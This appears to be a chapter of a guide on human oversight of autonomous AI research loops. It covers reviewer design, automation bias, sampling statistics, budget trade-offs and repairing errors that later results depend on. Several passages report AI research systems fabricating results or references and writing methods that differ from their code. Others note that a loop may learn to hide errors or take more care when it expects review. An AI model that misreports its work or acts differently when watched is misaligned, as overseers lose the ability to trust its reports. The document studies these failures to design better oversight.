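A replication agent can learn to expect agreement with the paper it is testing, and a person who has just read a system's confident report may also expect the findings to hold up. Held-out human reviewers take no part in the loop, and nobody feeds their verdicts back into it. They judge finished claims using the data and the record behind them.

### Why the verdicts stay outside

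Passing reviewers' comments back to a loop could help it improve. Ding and colleagues describe AI scientists that use feedback from automated reviewers, whose scores decide which papers the system keeps or serve as the reward when developers train it. But the system then learns what its reviewer accepts, which may differ from what is true.

Human review can stop being a good measure of a loop's error rate if the loop learns from the reviewers' verdicts, just as held-out data lose their value when a loop keeps testing rules on them. Suppose 100 of a loop's 1,000 results are wrong, and reviewers can spot the error in 50 of them. If the loop learns to avoid those 50 errors, the next reviewers will find nothing wrong in another 1,000 results, although 50 are still wrong. If it learns only to hide those errors, reviewers will again find nothing wrong, although all 100 are still wrong.

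The operator still has to correct the errors that reviewers find. One way is to have two panels, one that advises on corrections and another that only measures how often the loop is wrong. If the operator uses a verdict from the second panel to change the loop, the next measurement needs new results and preferably new reviewers.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the resulting errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook problems the system did not flag.

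Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being swayed by an AI system's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Reviewing a research claim is a different task, and the size of the bias varies with the task and the interface. Still, an operator should assume that expert reviewers are susceptible.

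According to the experiments that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, people rely less on an AI system if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations from the system can make over-reliance worse, though they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that is easy to check more than a persuasive account of it. A review could go like this:

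1. The reviewer receives the question, the methods and the raw data, without the system's conclusion.
2. The reviewer writes down what the data show and how certain the answer is.
3. The operator reveals the system's conclusion, its code and trace log, and any alarms from AI checkers.
4. The reviewer gives a second verdict and explains any change from the first.

The record has helped if a reviewer changes a verdict because of a line in the code, but if the reviewer changes it only because the system seemed sure, the first verdict is probably better.

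Human reviewers may also bring AI back into the process. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. These were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same papers, and borderline papers that received one were accepted at a rate 4.9 percentage points higher. Both studies had to infer who used AI. Still, an operator who pays for human review should ask reviewers to reach their first verdict without AI help, since a reviewer's chatbot may run on the same model as the loop.

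### What experts find in AI research

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, the AI scientist whose radiation hypotheses Nusrat and Nusrat tested. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos cited. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature.

| Type of statement | Share that experts found accurate | Number of statements (implied by the percentages) |
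| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 55 |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% | 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 102 |

The figure for interpretations is based on 11 accurate statements out of 19, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%. Newer systems may do better. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Similarly, when Ai2, the research institute behind AutoDiscovery, worked with medical researchers at Providence, some of the system's hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense to people who knew the field.

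*FARS* (2026) describes a larger review of papers by an automated research system of the same name. Fifty-five volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers, wrote 282 reviews of 140 machine-learning papers, with access to the code, logs and raw outputs. They gave the papers an average of 3.23 out of 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. An automated reviewer gave the system's papers an average of 5.00. The volunteers described at least one integrity problem in 44% of their reviews, such as a method that differed from the code (22 reviews), fabricated or untraceable results (21) or false references (16).

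We can't credit the whole difference to human judgement, because the volunteers had instructions to check each paper against its record, whereas the automated reviewer scored only the papers. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested was also more accurate when it had access to the record.

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) sent 37 AI-written papers through an automated conference review, which accepted ten. Three people then reviewed each accepted paper. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations and considered none of the systems' papers reliably ready to publish. The systems ran on old models such as GPT-4o, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.

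AI reviewers can do better than people on some measures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 human-written papers, nearly all from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether the criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The instructions limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the people had more room for minor points.

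The stronger reason for adding people is variety. Two AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers also had weaknesses that the people did not, including a poor grasp of subfield conventions. A person who knows those conventions may notice an assumption that every model accepts, as the chemists did when they questioned whether the A-Lab's crystals were ordered.

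### What experts miss

Human reviewers overlook most errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which they found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. In one such trial, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three papers, and reviewers for the *BMJ* found about three per paper.

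Reviewers also look less hard at results they like. In 1977 Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to judge manuscripts with identical methods but different results, and they were harsher when the results contradicted their theoretical views. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues ran a related experiment in 2010 with more than 200 reviewers for orthopaedic journals. Half received a manuscript reporting that one treatment worked better, and half received the same manuscript reporting no difference between treatments. Both versions contained the same five planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the no-difference version.

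A loop mostly sends out positive findings, so reviewers biased toward such findings would favour it. An operator can reduce the problem by asking reviewers to judge the methods before they see whether the result was positive.

Reviewers also disagree. Of the 95 FARS papers with at least two reviews, about a quarter had ratings that differed by four points or more. Only two of these papers averaged 6, compared with 14 of the 45 that had a single reviewer. A single favourable review is therefore weak evidence, and each sampled result should have at least two reviewers who do not confer before giving their first verdicts.

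### A sampling plan

An operator who cannot have every result reviewed can have a random sample reviewed. The calculation is the same as for planted cases, except that reviewers can miss errors. Let e be the share of the loop's results that are wrong and d the share of errors that reviewers notice. If they never reject a sound result, the chance that they find nothing wrong in n randomly chosen results is about

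(1 − d × e)ⁿ

The highest error rate compatible with a clean review, at 95% confidence, is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

| Results reviewed, none found wrong | Limit if reviewers notice every error | Limit if they notice half | Limit if they notice a third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% | 29% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

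When reviewers find no errors in 60 results, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5% if they catch every error and about 10% if they catch half. If they find two wrong results among the 60, the limit rises to about 10% even if they catch every error.

The sample has to come from a complete list of the loop's results, and the operator should draw it after those results are final. Otherwise the system might process results more carefully when it can predict that people will read them. The limit applies only to the results on that list, so the operator needs a new sample after a change of model, instrument or research topic.

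Reviewers who read only the riskiest results find more errors per hour but can't measure the overall error rate. Suppose software marks 200 of 1,000 results as risky because they are surprising or because AI checkers disagree about them. Of these, 40 are wrong, as are 20 of the other 800. Reviewers who catch every error in what they read would find, on average, 12 errors in 60 risky results and 3.6 in 60 results chosen at random from all 1,000. If they read only risky results, they will miss the other 20 errors and may conclude that 20% of the loop's results are wrong, when the true figure is 6%.

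It is often better to do both. The reviewers could read 30 random results from each group, and the operator would then weight the two error rates by the size of the groups:

overall error rate = 0.2 × rate among risky results + 0.8 × rate among the others

With the true rates of 20% and 2.5%, this gives 6%.

### Testing the reviewers

The operator can estimate d by planting errors among the results that the reviewers read. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%. At 60%, a clean review of 60 real results would put the error rate below about 8%. At 39%, the limit would be about 13%, which is the safer figure to report. (Because both numbers are uncertain, the overall confidence is then at least 92.5% instead of 95%.)

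The design Zubeldia and colleagues used for AI checkers, with clean copies and errors at three levels of severity, also works for people. The set should also contain omissions, such as a missing exclusion rule or a deleted control, because those were the only errors that every system in Litvak's test missed. If reviewers catch numerical slips but miss omissions, a single average for d would hide the problem.

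Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a reliable loop are also looking for something rare. An operator should therefore plant errors in every round, because reviewers may catch a larger share of errors in one special test with many errors than in ordinary reviews.

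### Every step, checkpoints or the final claim

Held-out reviewers judge results without steering the research. Somebody may still need to steer it, and researchers disagree about how closely.

People have the most control when they approve each step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes how its research team used to check each result before their tools moved on. The team concluded that their involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait. When they gave agents only a research area and told them to keep going, the agents produced more in a day than the supervised tools ever had. But the models had improved in the meantime, and people have checked only part of the output, so the comparison is better evidence of a gain in volume than of a gain in knowledge.

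In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) say people should stay engaged throughout and be substantially involved at crucial decision points. They suggest treating an agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They accept that routine work such as molecular screening may become highly automated, but think it is too early to relax oversight elsewhere.

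Reviewing only the final claim takes the least time, but adding a missing control or a better rival hypothesis at that stage requires new experiments. Kosmos, for example, did not let scientists intervene between cycles of a run, and its evaluators found that it sometimes went in unexpected directions.

In 2026, Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. They wanted to divide the work by task, and many would hand over data processing, coding, record-keeping and administration. They wanted to be able to check which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened. Several worried that tools would introduce confirmation bias into the literature search by retrieving only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 groups their concerns under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and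 transparency. The participants came from an existing network, and the interviews show what some scientists want but cannot show which safeguards work.

For most loops, checkpoints seem the best compromise. A person could approve the hypothesis and the criteria for success before the first experiment, then decide whether to continue after a failed control or before an expensive or dangerous step. Approving every step makes sense only where a single mistake could do serious harm. A person who makes these decisions has influenced the result, so someone else should do the review from outside the loop.

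### Who answers for the result

Resnik and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot be morally responsible. On their account, someone is morally responsible for an action only if they caused it, can make moral choices and had a duty regarding it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop is not to blame, but a parent who should have been watching may be. They argue that a scientist who uses an AI agent is in the parent's position and must oversee the agent, disclose what it did and answer for the work after publication, including correcting or retracting it.

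Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for a paper but denies that scientific authorship requires this. Levy suggests that scientists could drop the requirement, keep it but substantially change their current practices, or ask authors to answer only for their own contributions. Resnik and colleagues reply that someone has to be accountable when data turn out to be irreproducible or an analysis turns out to be flawed.

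Levy may be right about authorship, but a loop's operator still needs a named person who will investigate complaints and correct errors. That person's name on a paper is not evidence that the result is right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* observes that a responsible person who cannot check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". Accountability gives the named person a reason to check, but the operator has to supply the time, records and expertise to do it.

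### When results arrive faster than people can read them

The same researchers report that in a few weeks their agents produced material for 45 potential papers and eight experimental programmes. One person spending three working days on each would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check them all. Adding human reviewers would help only until somebody ran more agents.

One proposal is to have experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. The number of claims experts need to check barely depends on how many the loop produces. Finding no errors in a sample of 60 supports the same 5% upper limit on the error rate whether the sample comes from 1,000 claims or 100,000. But a 5% error rate among 100,000 claims would mean 5,000 wrong ones, and the audit would not identify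 them. Sampling can show whether a process is good enough for routine claims, but important claims need individual review.

Experts can also save time by setting the standard once and letting software apply it. In *Into the Unknown*, an AI system drafted the conditions that each follow-up paper had to meet, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. An AI judge then graded all 135 papers in 63 hours, whereas the agents had taken 1,943 hours to produce them. This approach applies the experts' judgement only to problems they anticipated, so people should still read a random sample of the papers that pass.

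A more radical reply is that people may not be needed as reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that agents found every known error in its material, including some major ones, before anyone had read it. But no independent human reviewers checked the same material, so there is no way to tell what the agents missed. A fairer test would be to give people and AI checkers the same planted errors.

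Resnik and colleagues would accept slower research, because they do not think efficiency justifies less rigour or accountability. The researchers with the backlog would rather release unreviewed results with a label on each claim stating who or what has checked it. A closed loop could also use these labels internally, following up an unreviewed result with small experiments but waiting for a person's verdict before basing months of work on it. That verdict would be part of the loop, so the operator could not also count it as held-out review.

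## Dividing a budget among the checks: a worked example

Human reviewers, outside laboratories and robots all cost money, so an operator has to decide how much to spend on each check. According to *NOVA* (2026), no general formula can set the split between producing ideas and verifying them, because the right split depends on how well a system ranks its candidates before testing. The example below shows what an operator gets for the money spent on each check. All its figures are invented, and an operator should replace them with local ones.

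The loop described earlier tests 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and reports 80 true findings and 45 false ones. Suppose each hypothesis is that a particular compound makes yeast grow faster. Chance explains 25 of the false findings. The other 20 come from a single artefact, in which the sensor registers a compound's colour as growth. Ten of these compounds are coloured from the start, and the other ten become coloured only after the yeast digest them.

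### Five checks for the price of 500 runs

The operator can spend as much on checking as 500 runs of the robot would cost. The plan has five stages:

1. For each finding, the robot measures a blank without yeast, which costs 0.2 runs. The blanks expose the ten compounds that are coloured from the start.
2. An AI checker reruns the registered analysis on the recorded data, at 0.05 runs per finding. Five of the lucky findings fail because they depended on leaving out a reading that the plan included.
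3. The robot repeats each remaining test twice. If one run detects 80% of the real effects, two pooled runs detect about 97%. Lucky findings pass again 5% of the time, and the artefacts always recur.
4. Another laboratory tests 20 findings, chosen at random, by counting cells under a microscope. This costs 8 runs per finding and is as accurate as the two pooled runs. If an artefact fails this test, the operator investigates and discovers the colour. The robot then removes the yeast from the other samples and measures the colour of the liquid, at 0.2 runs each.
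5. People review 15 of the findings that are left, at 5 runs each.

The table shows the average number of findings that remain after each stage:

| Stage | True findings | Lucky findings | Artefacts | Cost in runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First test | 80 | 25 | 20 | – |
| Blanks | 80 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| AI checker | 80 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Two repeats in the loop | 77.6 | 1 | 10 | 220 |
| Outside laboratory and colour test | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 174 |
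| Human review | 77.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75 |

The AI checker saves at least as much of the budget as it uses, because having five fewer findings to repeat saves ten repeats. It can't detect the artefact, since the recorded readings already include the colour. How many errors it catches also depends on how much it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one item, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine.

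The outside laboratory has a 92% chance of exposing the artefact. If it does, the colour test removes all ten remaining cases. Otherwise all ten survive, so the average number of survivors is 0.8. Running the internal repeats first makes the pattern easier for the operator to see, because about three quarters of the failures in the outside laboratory then come from the artefact. If the outside tests came first, most failures would come from luck or from missed real effects.

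The operator should send out a random sample of findings rather than whichever are easiest to test. *The Verification Wall in Microbial Metabolomics* (2026) points out that the cheapest chemical structures to confirm are those closest to what is already known, so confirming them adds little information.

In this example, the human review seems to add little for its share of the budget. The reviewers would see an average of only 0.3 false findings, so the table shows no removals. Even if they never missed an error, a clean review of 15 findings would only rule out error rates above about 18%. The review could be more useful in a real loop, where the reviewers might notice a kind of error that nobody had listed and the operator could then add a check for it. The example can't show this benefit because it contains only errors that its inventor thought of.

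### Spending everything on repeats

The same 500 runs could instead repeat each of the 125 findings four times. Pooling the four runs allows a stricter threshold, which lets through only 0.6% of lucky findings and loses only 0.6% of true ones. This plan keeps 79.5 true findings and removes nearly all the lucky ones, but keeps all 20 artefacts. About 80% of its surviving findings are true, compared with 98% under the divided plan.

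The result depends on the size of the artefact. The next table varies the number of artefacts but keeps the total number of false findings at 45, so the loop's first results would look the same to the operator in every row. Blanks still catch half of the artefacts.

| Artefacts among the 45 false findings | False findings left by repeats alone | False findings left by the divided plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
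| 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 0.3 |

In every row, repeats alone keep about 2.5 more true findings than the divided plan. With no artefacts, they also keep fewer false ones. If keeping a false finding does as much harm as losing a true one, the divided plan becomes better once the artefact accounts for about five of the 45 false findings. If a false finding does five times as much harm, that threshold falls to between two and three.

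The divided plan leaves the most false findings when the artefact is medium-sized. The 20 outside tests will almost certainly reveal a large artefact but can miss a small one.

The operator doesn't know the size of the artefact beforehand, so a sensible plan would be to start with the blanks and a few outside tests, and to put more of the budget into internal repeats only if neither finds anything wrong.

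### New experiments or repeats

The operator could also have used some of the 500 runs to test more compounds. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for a loop in which a confirmation uses as much of the budget as a first test. The best split provides just about enough confirmations for the loop's findings. In the yeast example, one test in eight produces a finding, so a total budget of 1,500 runs would be divided into about 1,333 first tests and 167 confirmations.

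The best split in this model does not depend on how many findings are false, because the model maximises the number of true findings that pass confirmation and does not penalise false ones that pass. The model assumes that errors are independent, which rules out a shared artefact. The split is a reasonable starting point for a loop whose errors are mostly random, but it would leave too little of the budget for checking the yeast loop.

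An operator should not let the agent decide how to split the budget. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models 60 noisy measurements each to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. On an artificial problem, simple scripted strategies used roughly 24% to 38% of their measurements for repeats. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often chose a winner it had measured only once. All five models chose worse candidates than the scripts did.

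The three models that repeated tests most did so less when given a list of untried candidates, but a summary of their own readings made little difference. They apparently repeated tests because they had run out of ideas. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the last round for repeats recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong candidate, so a loop should spread its repeats over the whole search.

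Repeats were not always worthwhile, though. On two problems based on real protein data, the best script used at most 1% of its measurements for repeats. The simulation included only random error, so it can't show how much of the budget an operator should use to look for artefacts.

### Results that rest on an error

A false finding can do more harm than a missed true one because later hypotheses may depend on it. Suppose a new hypothesis assumes that three earlier, independent findings are true. If 80% of findings are true, all three will be true only 51% of the time. If 98% are true, all three will be true 94% of the time.

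One sign error spread across three mathematics manuscripts and led OpenAI to withdraw them in October 2026. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to make their dependencies clearer.

Errors in a laboratory's records can also steer its later experiments. Liang and Liu (2026), in *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery*, simulated a loop whose records attached real measurements to the wrong proteins. When the mix-ups all pointed in the same direction, 36 to 47 of the 500 proteins the loop chose to test came from the affected group, compared with about three expected by chance. Most of those 36 to 47 performed poorly. The same number of random mix-ups had almost no effect. Held-out data from the same records would have contained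 the same wrong pairings.

To undo such damage, the operator needs a dependency record that links each hypothesis to the findings behind it, and each finding to its data, instrument, calibration and code version. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol from *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* supplies part of this record by logging which earlier hypotheses an agent refined or merged to make a new one. These links matter because new hypotheses inherit confidence from the ones they build on. Hypotheses that did not build on earlier ones started with an average probability of 0.35, while merged ones started at 0.81, which is already above the protocol's threshold for support.

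When somebody discovers an error, the repair has five steps:

1. Stop. The operator halts experiments that depend on the faulty result or instrument and saves a copy of the loop's current state.
2. Trace. Software follows the links forward to every hypothesis, decision and report that used the result.
3. Withdraw. The software marks these as unsupported and keeps the old entries. In *EULER* (2026), a system for mathematical research, each withdrawal records its source, its reason, the version and everything it affects.
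4. Retest. The loop repeats the affected work in order, starting with the earliest result, because later experiments may no longer make sense. Results that still hold can stay, as in the system that *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) describes.
5. Retrain. The operator refits the loop's models without the withdrawn data and removes the result from the notes that its language models read. Otherwise the loop will continue to choose experiments as if the result were true.

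*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this for computational research. It finds the earliest weak point in a chain of evidence, deletes what depends on it and regenerates the deleted parts in order. If a repair creates more weak points or breaks a chain that was sound, it returns to an earlier version. In tests, 38% of its claims were supported, compared with 27% for the best competing system. Because most claims still lacked adequate support, this kind of repair cannot replace the checks on the claims themselves.

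Deleting everything downstream of a false finding can also remove claims that still have support. Suppose a claim about yeast rests on findings A and B together, or on finding C alone. If A turns out to be false, C still supports the claim. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, built a ledger that records such combinations and withdraws a claim only when no complete set of support remains. The ledger marks such a claim "stale" because it may still be true.

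Kumar and colleagues tried the ledger on 13 real corrections to scientific software. Each time, it withdrew the affected claim, flagged the manuscript and restored the claim once new evidence arrived. But the developers had entered the links themselves, and the ledger cannot follow a link that nobody recorded. In simulations, removing 5% of the links left 17% of the invalid statements in place, and removing 10% left 24%. One missing link can cause serious errors when a claim needs several findings, because the ledger won't withdraw the claim if the unlinked finding is withdrawn.

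The operator should therefore also trace by instrument and date, back to the last successful check.

### When to pause the loop

Xu and colleagues recommend fixing the triggers for a pause before the run starts. For a loop like the one in the example, the operator could pause when any of these things happens:

- A reference sample or blank gives a reading outside its limits.
- The loop's predictions for its random experiments miss by more than the error the operator set in advance.
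- The loop gives the wrong answer to a planted case that it used to get right.
- Three or more of the 20 outside tests fail. Without an artefact, only about one would fail on average, and three or more would fail less than 10% of the time. A single failure still deserves an investigation.
- Somebody finds an error, and the dependency record cannot show which results rest on it.

During the pause, the operator sets aside all measurements taken since the last successful check, recalibrates the instrument and measures the reference samples again. If they pass, the loop can restart. Xu and colleagues also advise reporting which records the fault invalidated and whether leaving them out changes any conclusion.

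Sometimes pausing one line of research is enough. Liang and Liu compare a group's share of the next batch with its share of all the candidates. If the ratio is higher than in any trial run without a systematic fault, the software replaces that group's candidates with the next best ones from other groups, and someone checks the records. When the researchers had told the software which group to watch, this method blocked more than 99.9% of the misdirected protein experiments before they ran. A version that watched every group blocked about two thirds and also stopped some legitimate lines of research. A good discovery can also make a loop concentrate on one group, so researchers should check the records before they withdraw a result.
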